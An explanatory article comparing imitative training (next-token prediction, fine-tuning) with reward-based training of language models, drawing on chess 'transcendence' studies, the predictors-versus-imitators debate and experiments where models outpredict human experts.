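# Imitative and non-imitative training of large language models: what copying people and scoring outputs can each teach

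## Two kinds of training signal

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, a program draws one token at random from those probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats the step. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it:

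p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

A model is therefore a probability distribution over all possible texts. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, and so changes which texts are likely.

Training can use two kinds of signal. Imitative training raises the probability the model assigns to a target supplied from outside, such as a page somebody wrote or a label somebody chose. In non-imitative training, the model produces outputs that are then scored, and the high-scoring ones become more likely. The scores may come from a person, a model of people's preferences, an answer key, a test suite, a proof checker or the rules of a game. The kind of signal affects whether, and in what sense, a model can become better than people at a task.

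Developers normally use both, one after the other. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text, which produces a base model. The RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the later work into instruction tuning on questions paired with good answers, tuning to human preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Reinforcement learning methods adjust a model to raise its expected score from a judge, and a verifiable reward is a score from an automatic check. Lambert shows the effect of the later stages with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, gave the right name and then continued with web clutter, including a remark about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the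 later stages, named George W. Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

### Copying a target

The imitative objective is an average over pairs of a prompt x and a supplied target t:

minimise the average of −log p(t | x)

−log p is 0 when the model gives the target a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability shrinks. With natural logarithms, it is 0.69 for a target at 50% and 4.6 for a target at 1%. For a long target, the values for each token are added together, because the logarithm turns the product above into a sum. Textbooks call this total the cross-entropy loss, and minimising it maximum likelihood estimation. Maximum likelihood estimation is the dominant method in both pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, which is further next-token prediction on chosen prompts and answers (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024, *Imitating Language via Scalable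 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

The gradient of an objective is the direction of parameter change that increases it fastest. Here each training step makes the supplied target slightly more likely and, because probabilities add up to 1, makes the other outputs less likely overall. The formula has no term for whether the target is correct.

If 50% of people answer A to a question, 30% answer B and 20% answer C, a model's average loss on a large sample of their answers is lowest when it assigns the three answers exactly those probabilities. If B is correct, a model that imitates people perfectly is right 30% of the time, as often as they are.

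A sampling setting called temperature can change these figures without any training. Sampling at temperature T raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the outputs that were already most likely. At T = 0.5, A rises to 66% and B falls to 24%. Low temperature acts somewhat like a majority vote, so it favors A here even though A is wrong.

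During imitative training, the model predicts each token after a passage that somebody else wrote, but when it writes an answer longer than one word, it has to continue its own text. According to Wulfmeier and colleagues, a mistake leads to a passage unlike the training data, which makes further mistakes more likely, so errors compound as the output grows.

### Scoring the model's own outputs

The non-imitative objective needs no target, only a score r(x, y) for whatever output y the model produces:

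maximise the average of r(x, y), with y drawn from p(y | x)

An answer key returns a bare number, with no indication of how the parameters should change to improve it. Policy-gradient methods get round this with an identity. The gradient of the expected score equals

the average of r(x, y) · ∇ log p(y | x), with y drawn from p(y | x)

where ∇ log p(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that makes y more likely. The procedure is to sample some outputs, score them, and push the parameters towards each output in proportion to its score. A positive score makes an output more likely and a negative score makes it less likely, as Lambert explains. Practitioners usually subtract a baseline first, often the average score of several outputs for the same prompt (GRPO, the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, works this way). A wrong answer worth 0 then counts as negative. The subtraction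 leaves the expected gradient as it was but makes estimates from a handful of samples much less noisy.

In the example, if a judge gives 1 for B and 0 for A and C, enough training will lead the model to answer B every time. Its accuracy rises from 30% to 100%, and nobody has to write a new answer for it to copy.

### Fine-tuning as a policy gradient

Formally the two objectives are close relatives. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite the push that supervised fine-tuning gives towards a target t as

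∇ log p(t | x) = the average of (m(y) / p(y | x)) · ∇ log p(y | x), with y drawn from p(y | x)

where m(y) is 1 if y matches the target exactly and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is a policy gradient. Its judge rewards the supplied target alone, and the weight 1/p makes up for how seldom the model would have produced that target by itself.

Suppose the model has one adjustable number for each of the three answers and converts these into probabilities with the softmax, the usual exponential formula. One training example with B as its target pushes the numbers for A, B and C by −0.5, +0.7 and −0.2. The expected policy gradient, with a reward of 1 for B, pushes them by −0.15, +0.21 and −0.06. This push has the same direction but only 0.3 times the length, because B's current probability is 0.3. If B's probability were one in a thousand, the push from imitation would be a thousand times as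 large as the expected push from reward.

Wu and colleagues treat the weight as a defect because low-probability targets cause very large updates. They cancel it by multiplying the loss on each token by that token's probability. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, averaged 15.9% on five mathematics benchmarks before fine-tuning, 18.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after fine-tuning with the corrected loss. However, the weight also lets a demonstration teach a model something it hardly ever does.

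They present the rewriting as only a theoretical lens, and it leaves out who produces the outputs. In ordinary fine-tuning, the answers come from a fixed set of demonstrations rather than from the model. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) notes that every token in these demonstrations gets the same positive credit, whether careless or decisive. Whoever assembles the set must already have good answers, whereas a judge only has to recognise them.

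Imitation also doesn't show the model which outputs are bad. Fine-tuning on B lowers the probabilities of A and C only because probabilities must sum to one, and it would lower the probability of a second correct answer in different words for the same reason. A judge can reward both correct answers and penalise particular mistakes. These penalties can account for much of the improvement. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes work in which penalising wrong answers alone often matched or beat standard reinforcement learning.

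In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) object to describing fine-tuning as simple imitation. They prove that it also implicitly fits a reward for every token. They then extract that reward from fine-tuned models and train on it, which gives better results on instruction-following benchmarks than fine-tuning alone. The objection is mathematically sound, but the extracted reward is fitted to explain the demonstrations, so it adds no outside evidence about which answer is right.

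### The KL penalty

Pure reward leaves no room for second-best outputs. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call the result distribution collapse: the model ends up producing only the top-scoring text, and fluency and variety suffer on the way. They argue that even a flawless judge would not prevent this, because any probability on a lesser output reduces the expected score. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the starting model p₀:

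maximise (expected score) − β · KL(p, p₀)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p(y)/p₀(y)) over outputs drawn from p. It is 0 when the two distributions agree, and β sets the strength of the penalty. (Some papers call β a temperature as well, though it is not the sampling setting.) The best possible p has a simple form:

p(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever makes the probabilities sum to 1. The reason is that the whole objective equals β log Z minus β times the divergence of p from this distribution, so it peaks when the two coincide.

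Suppose the starting model is the perfect imitator, the reward for B is 1, and β = 0.5. Then exp(1/0.5) is about 7.39, and the three weights are 0.5 for A, 0.3 × 7.39 = 2.22 for B and 0.2 for C. Dividing by their sum gives A 17%, B 76% and C 7%. Raising B to 100% would be worse overall, because the penalty would rise from 0.22 to 0.60 while the expected score would rise only from 0.76 to 1. B ends up above 99.9% with a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, and at 41% with a stronger one of β = 2. A and C stay in a ratio of five to two in every case because the judge gives them the same score.

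The formula is older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) connects it with the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and with control theory from the 2000s, and says language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. The formula applies whether the score, r, reflects human preference or checked correctness; only the source of r differs, according to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026). Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence, and they attribute the method's success more to the penalty than to the pursuit of reward. Later practice fits that view less well, since Lambert reports that many recipes for reasoning models now omit the penalty entirely.

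Now suppose that people never answered B. Then p₀(B) is 0, and 0 times exp(r/β) is 0 whatever the reward, so the penalised optimum never produces B either. Dropping the penalty does not help, because the policy gradient is computed only from outputs that the model samples. Real models give every token some tiny probability, so in practice "never" means too rarely to be sampled during training.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this by rewarding models for producing one film quotation. Qwen2-7B produced it in 3.5% of samples before training and 99.9% after. Qwen3-8B produced it in none of 10,000 samples beforehand, and reward alone left its rate at zero. When the researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to imitate the quotation, its rate rose to 42.8%, and reward could then raise it to 100%.

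More detailed scoring loosens the constraint. On one competition mathematics problem, training raised a model's success rate from 3.9% to 10% when only the final answer counted, and to 92% when the judge gave partial credit for intermediate steps. Clay and colleagues conclude that detailed rewards can teach behaviour that the base model almost never produces. The result supports a weaker claim, because 3.9% means the model already succeeded about five times in 128 tries. A version whose success rate they had deliberately lowered to 0% never reached the right answer even with partial credit, although its partial scores rose.

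Coverage is the probability a model gives to good answers before it trains on reward. In the example, the coverage of the right answer is 30%. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) make this precise by measuring how often a response drawn from the data has, under the model, at most 1/N of its probability in the data. If this is rare and the data contain good responses, roughly N samples from the model will usually include a good one. They prove that next-token prediction tends to build such coverage, and show that the cross-entropy loss can be a poor guide to it.

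### Sorting the usual methods

| Method | Source of the outputs | Signal | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Authors of web pages, books and code | The next token | Imitative |
| Instruction tuning | People or another model | The next token of a good answer | Imitative |
| Label prediction | Human annotators | The label they chose | Imitative |
| Distillation | Another model | Its outputs or its probabilities | Imitative |
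| Training on human preferences | The model in training | Score from people or a preference model | Non-imitative |
| Training on AI feedback | The model in training | Another model's verdict | Non-imitative |
| Training on answer checks | The model in training | A matching answer or a passed test | Non-imitative |
| Training on game results | The model in training | A win or a loss | Non-imitative |

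The demonstrator, whose output the model copies, can be a person or another model. According to Lambert's *Lecture 7*, model-written data has largely replaced human data in the later stages of training, partly because it is cheaper and faster to collect. Imitation learning and distillation both take their targets from outside the model being trained, but some surveys treat them separately. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) does so because an imitator receives only the action that the expert chose, while a distilled model can receive the teacher's full probability distribution.

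Training on human preferences includes an imitative step. Annotators compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a preference model to predict which output in a pair people will pick, as in any other label prediction task. Developers then use the preference model to score new outputs from the language model. The language model can then produce answers that the annotators could not have written, but the standard of quality comes from the annotators' choices, including their errors.

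Fine-tuning on a model's own filtered outputs lies between the two kinds, because the model imitates its own answers but a judge selects which ones. Lambert calls this rejection sampling and counts it among the most widely used and least documented methods in preference tuning. Developers sample several answers to each prompt, keep the one with the highest score, and fine-tune on it with the ordinary imitative loss. In the example, four draws from the imitator include at least one B with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, so a model that copies the best of four produces B almost exactly as often as the penalised optimum did at β = 0.5. A second round raises this to 99.7%. Jiang and colleagues cite a formal result that fine-tuning on curated data optimises a lower bound on a reinforcement-learning objective with a sparse reward. If B never occurs among the draws, the filter cannot select it.

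Direct preference optimisation is also hard to classify. It trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, without a separate preference model, using a loss derived from the exponential formula above. The pairs usually come from a fixed set, as in imitation, but the loss explicitly penalises the rejected output.

### Three meanings of "beyond human"

A model that exceeds human performance may be better at the task than the average contributor to its training data, better than the best contributor, or able to do something found nowhere in the human record.

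A model can beat the average contributor without any new knowledge. In the example, it only needs an accuracy above 30%, and sampling at low temperature alone would achieve that on questions where the most common answer is right.

The best contributor is harder to beat, since some of the people who answered B may be experts who are right on nearly every question of that sort. A model can still beat every individual by combining what different people know. If one contributor knows only chemistry and another only law, a model that copies each of them on the right subject will outscore both on an exam covering the two, even though all its answers were already in the data. Whether a model can beat the best contributor therefore depends largely on how broad the task is.

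An output beyond the record is one that no person had produced, such as a proof of an open conjecture. Answering B does not qualify, even 100% of the time, because 30% of people had already given that answer. A model that starts from imitation can still produce outputs beyond the record. It multiplies token probabilities that it has generalised from many texts, so it gives some probability to sentences and chains of reasoning that nobody has written, and a judge can pick out the good ones. A model that was only a table of past answers could not produce such outputs, just as it could not answer B if nobody had said B.

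Imitation alone can also produce new outputs. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis say that an imitator is not generally meant to outperform its expert, but that it can respond to situations the expert never covered and handle problems far larger than the expert could manage. Without a judge to score them, the quality of those outputs depends on how well the expert's pattern carries over to the new case.

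## Chess models trained only on weaker players' games

Chess players and chess models can be rated on the same scale, so a model can be compared directly with the people it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three small language models only on games from the chess site Lichess in which both players were below a chosen rating. Two of the three became clearly stronger than any player whose games they had trained on, although their moves were never scored during training.

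An earlier example is Maia, a family of neural networks that predict human moves, with one version for each level of player between 1100 and 1900. Every version plays above the level of its training games. The weakest plays at around 1500, according to Zhang and Malach (2024), who describe it in a blog post as the main inspiration for the *Transcendence* study, which has the same name as the post. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, compare this version to a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes average out.

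### Training and rating the models

Lichess rates players with Glicko-2. The older Elo system treats every rating as equally precise, as Glicko-2's inventor explains in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* (Glickman, 2000). Glicko-2 attaches an uncertainty to each rating, which shrinks as a player's results become consistent and grows after surprising ones. A new account starts at 1500 ± 1000, according to Lichess' *How does Glicko-2 rating works?*, and the average player is also at about 1500. Under the usual formula, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should take about 76% of the game points, and one rated 500 above should take about 95%.

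The three models, called ChessFormers, had 50 million parameters each. Their training games came from a Lichess archive of about a billion games played between January and October 2023, with players' ratings capped at 1000, 1300 or 1500, depending on the model. Each game was a line of text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the model learned to predict the next character. It was not given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. The text included the game's result, but only after the last move.

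To get opponents with known ratings for the evaluation, Zhang and colleagues first had three levels of the chess engine Stockfish play several hundred games against Maia bots on Lichess. These games gave the levels ratings of about 1552, 1842 and 2142. Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each level. It had five attempts to produce a legal move and lost the game if all five were illegal.

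The models with caps of 1000 and 1300 reached about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always produces its most likely next character. Elsewhere the paper gives the 1000-cap model a rating closer to 1450, which would still earn it about 93% of the points against a player rated 1000. Neither model exceeded its cap at high temperatures, and the model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature. Imitation therefore produced two models stronger than any player in their training data, but they were only about as good as an average Lichess player.

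### Why exact imitation cannot beat the best demonstrator

Zhang and colleagues define transcendence as a model earning a higher average reward than its best demonstrator:

R(model) > max(R(f₁), …, R(fₖ))

Here f₁ to fₖ are the k demonstrators, which the paper calls experts even when they play weakly. Each gives a probability distribution over moves for every position, and R is the expected reward averaged over test positions. The paper uses the reward only to measure performance, not to train the model.

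The theory assumes that all demonstrators face the same positions and that a demonstrator picked uniformly at random supplies each training example. It also gives the model unlimited data and the capacity to fit any distribution. The cross-entropy loss is then lowest when the model reproduces the average of its demonstrators:

f̄(y | x) = (f₁(y | x) + … + fₖ(y | x)) / k

Expected reward is linear in these probabilities, so the reward of the average is the average of the rewards:

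R(f̄) = (R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ)) / k ≤ max(R(f₁), …, R(fₖ))

If three players find the best move 20%, 30% and 70% of the time, a model that imitates them perfectly and is sampled at temperature 1 finds it 40% of the time. It matches the best player only if all three are equally good.

### Low temperature as a majority vote

Lowering the temperature breaks the linearity. As the temperature approaches 0, all the probability goes to the output with the largest share of the average, which is like letting the demonstrators vote and choosing the winner. Zhang and colleagues prove that if always choosing the winner scores higher on average than the best demonstrator, then so does sampling at any sufficiently low temperature.

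Suppose 60% of players find the best move in a position and the other 40% split evenly among four mistakes. A model that has learned these frequencies exactly plays the best move 60% of the time at temperature 1, 90% at 0.5 and almost always at 0.001. If instead 60% make the same mistake and 40% find the best move, the model plays the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1, 31% at 0.5 and almost never at 0.001. Lowering the temperature favors the most common move, so 20% of players finding the best move can be enough if each mistake is less common.

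A vote can also be right when each voter alone would be wrong. Suppose one player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise moves too far left, while another finds it 40% of the time and otherwise moves too far right. Each player's most frequent move is a mistake, but averaging their choices gives the best move 40% and each mistake 30%, so the vote always picks the best move.

Zhang and colleagues prove transcendence in two idealised cases. In one, a single demonstrator plays a random move a fixed share of the time and the best move otherwise. The random moves are spread evenly over the options, so the best move remains the most likely, and sampling at low temperature removes the noise. One demonstrator is therefore enough, provided the errors differ from one occasion to the next.

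In the other case, each demonstrator plays perfectly in a different kind of position and randomly in the rest. Suppose there are ten demonstrators, ten equally common kinds of position, and 30 legal moves, one of them best. Each demonstrator then plays the best move 13% of the time, and so does a model that imitates them exactly at temperature 1. In every position, one demonstrator knows the best move and the other nine guess at random, so the best move has an average probability of 13% and each alternative has 3%. At low temperature, the model therefore picks the best move every time. Both proofs assume that people make mistakes evenly at random, but real players do not.

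The chess models also depart from the theory because they produce characters rather than whole moves, so sampling at low temperature amounts to a separate vote on each character. If a queen move has 40% and two knight moves have 30% each, the first character will be N for knight, with 60%, and the model will play a move that was not the most popular.

A larger gap in the voting explanation is that most positions after about move 15 occur only once in the data, so there are hardly ever several votes to count. The model has to use similar positions to estimate how players would have voted. Zhang and colleagues support this reading with a map of the model's internal representations, in which positions with similar winning chances lie near one another. However, the map doesn't establish that the model's estimates match what a real crowd would play.

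### Where the extra strength comes from

To see which moves improved, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at temperature 0.001 against the weakest Stockfish level. For each move ChessFormer made, they sampled 100 alternatives at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each one.

| Temperature | Estimated chance of winning | Stockfish's first choice | Among its top three | Among its top five |
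|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

The lowest temperature produced an average gain of 2.15 percentage points per move, but the gain was above 5 points in some positions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from large gains in a small set of positions rather than slight gains everywhere. This fits how weak players tend to lose, which is by playing reasonably until they make one serious blunder. The figures are better evidence that the gains vary between positions than that only a few positions matter, since two points per move also add up over a 38-move game.

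### Why the model capped at 1500 stayed there

Zhang and colleagues suggest that 1000-rated players play like 1500-rated players with added noise, but that 1500-rated players don't play like noisy 2000-rated ones. Sampling at a low temperature can remove the noise, but it can't add knowledge that the players lack.

They looked for support in the diversity of the players' moves. For each rating cap, they sampled a million games, kept the roughly 3,000 positions with more than 100 recorded moves, and calculated the entropy of the players' moves in each. On their scale, 0 means everyone plays the same move and 1 means all legal moves are equally common. Average entropy fell as the cap rose, so the data for the 1500 model were the least diverse.

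This is weak evidence about the cause because the common positions come mostly from openings and endgames, and there are only three models to compare. Entropy also can't distinguish helpful from harmful diversity. In the example above, 60% of votes on the best move and 60% on a shared mistake give the same entropy if the remaining votes split in the same way. But the majority always picks the best move in the first case and the mistake in the second.

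A small simulation tests diversity more directly. Five artificial demonstrators labelled data in ten categories, each using a differently distorted copy of the correct rule. The model trained on their labels beat the best demonstrator when the distortions were large and the temperature was low.

Human players share mistakes. Anderson and colleagues report that even when someone makes a terrible blunder, Maia predicts that exact move more than a quarter of the time. In one position, its versions predict that players will keep choosing a tempting but wrong pawn move until they reach a rating of about 1500, so a majority vote among weaker players would select that move. Training with a judge can get a model past such errors. The judge can score games of self-play or, as in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), reward models pre-trained on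 human games for solving puzzles.

Model size and playing from text without a board do not seem enough to explain why all three models finished near 1500. In matches reported in *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026), Badanin's own chess model, which is four times as large, beat ChessFormer 1500 by a margin equivalent to 363 rating points but beat Chess-GPT by only 166. That makes Chess-GPT roughly 200 points stronger than ChessFormer, although the two are the same size and both read games as characters. The comparison is indirect, and the matches allowed only legal moves, so ChessFormer could not lose by making an illegal one.

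Training on a stronger player's games does not guarantee a stronger model either. Badanin fine-tuned a model on games by Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top players. The model went from predicting 54% of Nakamura's moves to about 57%, but its rating against Stockfish fell from 1890 to 1850, well short of grandmaster strength. In the theory, an imitator of Nakamura would play as well as he does, but this model learned to predict more of his moves without learning the calculation behind them.

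### Selecting and combining what people know

Voting treats every demonstrator alike. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the voting effect skill denoising and add two other ways for an imitator to outperform its sources. In skill selection, the model follows the demonstrators who tend to know the subject. In skill generalisation, it combines pieces of knowledge that no single person has all of.

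They tested all three with an invented world of about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts, such as where a character died or who governs a place. The names were fictional so that the models would not have seen the facts in pre-training. Simulated demonstrators, each with some true and some false beliefs, wrote paragraphs about the entities. After training on these paragraphs, a model had to complete statements of fact.

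In the denoising experiment, each false belief swapped one entity for another of the same type, chosen independently at random. With 100 demonstrators who each knew only 20% of the facts, a fine-tuned GPT-2 (a small language model from 2019) got more than 80% right at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the demonstrators', as the impossibility result predicts. Adding demonstrators helped because one person's false belief then made up a smaller share of the text about any fact.

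Denoising could beat even the best human, but only if the crowd's most common answer is right on the questions that the best human gets wrong. On hard questions, people who share a misconception are likely to outvote the few specialists who are right. Denoising is therefore mainly a way to beat the typical person. It beat the best demonstrators in the chess study because the rating cap had excluded all the strong players. Zhang and colleagues say that denoising offers no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond what a human expert could devise.

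Selection drops the assumption that everyone writes equally about everything, and with it the impossibility result at temperature 1. For two demonstrators a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that transcendence requires

the average over test questions of (r_a − r_b) · (g_a − g_b) > 0

where r_a and r_b are their expected rewards on a question, and g_a and g_b are the probabilities that a training example about it comes from each of them. In other words, people must write more about the things they know better than the other person. The condition is necessary but not sufficient.

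In the earlier example of a chemist and a lawyer, suppose each gets 90% of the questions right in their own subject and 10% in the other, on an exam split equally between the two. Each scores 50%. If both write equally about both subjects, an exact imitator at temperature 1 also scores 50%. If each instead writes 80% of the text on their own subject, the imitator scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%, or 74%, which is higher than either person's score. It would still score lower than the lawyer on the law questions, because its accuracy on any single question can't exceed that of the best-informed person it imitates.

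In the corresponding experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each demonstrator expertise in some of them. Even when each demonstrator knew only 1% of the facts, a model trained on enough demonstrators achieved near-perfect accuracy. The model did better when demonstrators kept more closely to what they knew. Abreu and colleagues justify selection by noting that non-experts share misconceptions, but the false beliefs here were again independent random substitutions, so some of the success may have come from voting.

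Generalisation concerns questions that no demonstrator can answer. If one person knows who wrote a film and another knows which award that writer received, neither alone can name the award won by the film's writer. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on the separate facts and on up to 80,000 two-step questions, each combining two facts from one person's area. They then asked it questions that needed facts from two people's areas.

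With all 80,000 examples, the model answered 34% of the new questions correctly, against 20% for a shortcut that guesses from the second relation alone. Rewording the separate facts in several ways raised this to 37%, while rewording the two-step examples made no difference. When the model could write down the intermediate entity before answering, its accuracy rose above 60%. This turns the problem into two single-fact questions, each of which somebody in the data could answer, and much of the difficulty then lies in selection.

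Abreu and colleagues explain the ability by a preference for simple solutions. A model can memorise every two-step answer separately, or store the single facts and a rule for chaining them. Chaining takes less storage once the two-step examples outnumber the single facts by enough to offset the storage the rule needs. Here there were 80,000 two-step examples and 54,500 single facts, yet the model still failed on about two-thirds of the new questions when it had to answer directly. Either the rule is hard to learn or the preference for simplicity is weaker than Abreu and colleagues assume.

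Of the three routes, only generalisation could let a model outperform the best human on a single question, because the answer need not appear anywhere in the data. The experiment demonstrates this for chains of two facts, which a person who knew both could easily join. Abreu and colleagues exclude the discovery of new skills from their taxonomy.

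## Pre-training on web text

Pre-training uses the chess models' training objective on web pages, books and code. The writers range from schoolchildren to leading specialists, and much of the text describes events they didn't control. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that learning from human-written text doesn't in itself limit a model to human-level ability, because predicting a text can take more ability than writing it.

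### Predicting a text and writing it

Yudkowsky's simplest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. Whoever compiled the list could pick the primes first and multiply them, which is easy at any size. A model that predicts the text from left to right is given the product first and has to factor it, which is much harder.

Suppose the primes have four digits and the smaller one always comes first. A model that ignores the product and spreads its probability evenly over the 1,061 four-digit primes has a loss of about 7 on the first factor, while a model that can factor the product has a loss of 0. Training therefore continues to favor better factoring long after the model can factor as well as the compiler.

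Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to factor large numbers, but he also gives more ordinary examples of text that can be harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found, which the researchers may not have been able to guess beforehand. A writer can spend days on a passage that the model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. Predicting which mistake a person will make can also take more knowledge than making it.

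Pre-training is still imitative in that it raises the probability of supplied text. In his title, Yudkowsky uses "imitator" more narrowly, to mean a system that needs only the abilities of whoever it copies.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied under Yudkowsky's post the next day. Kulveit agrees that the task doesn't limit a model to human ability, but objects that we can infer little from this about what a model will learn. Some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, and the difficulty of that task doesn't make them better at it. A model has limited computation, so training will tend to use it where it lowers the loss most efficiently. Predicting a person's random slips would usually waste computation. The most efficient way to predict systematic mistakes is often to reproduce the reasoning that led to them, which would make the model think more like a person.

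Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, makes a similar point in the same discussion with a version of rock paper scissors in which each player sees an encrypted copy of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a player who wins a third of the games has obviously not broken it. Christiano expects a good enough predictor to become much smarter than people. Before that point, a model may owe much of its ability to copying useful steps of human reasoning. One test is to have the model predict the outcome of a news story directly, then predict the words of a person thinking the story through. If the second method gives better forecasts, the model is benefiting from the human steps.

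These positions are compatible. Yudkowsky refutes an argument for a ceiling, and Kulveit and Christiano deny that his refutation shows how capable a real model will become. One contributor to a later review of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* considered the question academic by 2024, because developers were adding other kinds of training. It still matters because later training on rewards depends on the coverage that pre-training provides.

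The order of information in a text can also help the model. Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, points out that people often describe an outcome before the events that led to it. If records of chess games named the winner first, a user could ask the model to continue a game that White wins, and it would favor moves associated with winning. This wasn't possible with the ChessFormers because their records gave the result after the last move. A commenter called titotal doubts that this would help enough, because the model would still be matching patterns in human games, while an engine such as Stockfish isn't limited to those patterns.

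### People against models at next-token prediction

By 2022, models were better than people at predicting the next token. For *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) built a website where players went through random passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, guessing each token before seeing the right one. Sixty people, paid $30 an hour, made 18,530 guesses.

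The human players guessed the next token correctly 29% of the time. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model when it appeared in 2020, was right 56% of the time on the same data. Even GPT-Neo-125M, a model about a thousand times smaller, beat every player. Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and they scored between 26% and 32%.

Some of the gap came from the format, because tokens are often fragments of words, which people aren't used to predicting. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole-word tokens, the gap shrank considerably. This filter also removed many rare names, which models know better than people do, and that may have helped the players too.

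Guessing the likeliest token isn't quite what models train for, so a second experiment estimated people's perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A predictor that gave every actual token a probability of 25% would have a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, so the researchers showed 54 people pairs of candidates and asked how likely each was to be the real one. If h(x) is the probability that a person gives to token x, and y is the real token, then

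h(y) = 1 / (the sum over all tokens x of h(x)/h(y))

because the probabilities add up to 1. The researchers estimated the sum from a sample of likely tokens, using the small version of GPT-2 to choose them. People again did worse than fairly small models. The estimate rests on only 120 passages, but its known bias is towards perplexities that are too low, which would have flattered the players.

The same small models were far worse than people at answering questions or writing code. One reason is that the loss counts every token equally. Another commenter under Yudkowsky's post gives the example of a sentence about a rainy day in Nairobi that calls the city "the capital of" some country. People care whether the model names the right country, but it gets as much credit for predicting "capital". *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have predicted tokens better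 than people by storing more general knowledge than people can, and that a good next-token predictor may still plan badly.

### Text that records measurements

A model that imitates people's opinions learns those opinions, but a paper's results section reports a measurement. In the example with three answers, suppose 50% of scientists would guess A before an experiment and only 30% would guess B. If the experiment gives B, the published paper reports B. A model that learns to predict such papers is imitating their text, but the experiment determined which answer the text reports.

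*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) used a benchmark called BrainBench to test whether models learn enough from such papers to predict new findings. BrainBench has 200 pairs of abstracts. Each pair contains an abstract published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and a version in which neuroscientists changed the result but left the background and methods alone. For instance, they might turn a decrease into an increase or swap the roles of two brain regions, then adjust the rest to keep the abstract coherent. The task was to pick the original.

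Luo and colleagues calculated the perplexity of each version and counted the one with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. The 15 models averaged 81.4% accuracy, against 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists, where guessing would give 50%. Counting only answers from neuroscientists in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the item raised the human score to just 66.2%. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as larger ones. Base models did better than versions tuned for conversation, which suggests that the ability came from pre-training.

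Luo and colleagues checked for memorisation in several ways. One check compared each abstract's perplexity with how well zlib, a file-compression program, could shrink it. A passage that is hard to compress but unsurprising to the model has probably been memorised. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. The models also did no better on papers from early 2023, which were more likely to have had a preprint in the training data. The researchers also trained a small model from scratch on older neuroscience papers, without preprints or the test items, and it too beat the experts.

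The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they were using more than the wording of those sentences. But researchers write an abstract's opening after they know the result, and they may choose background that hints at it. The experts saw the same hints, so the comparison is fair, but picking the original abstract is easier than forecasting an experiment's result from its design.

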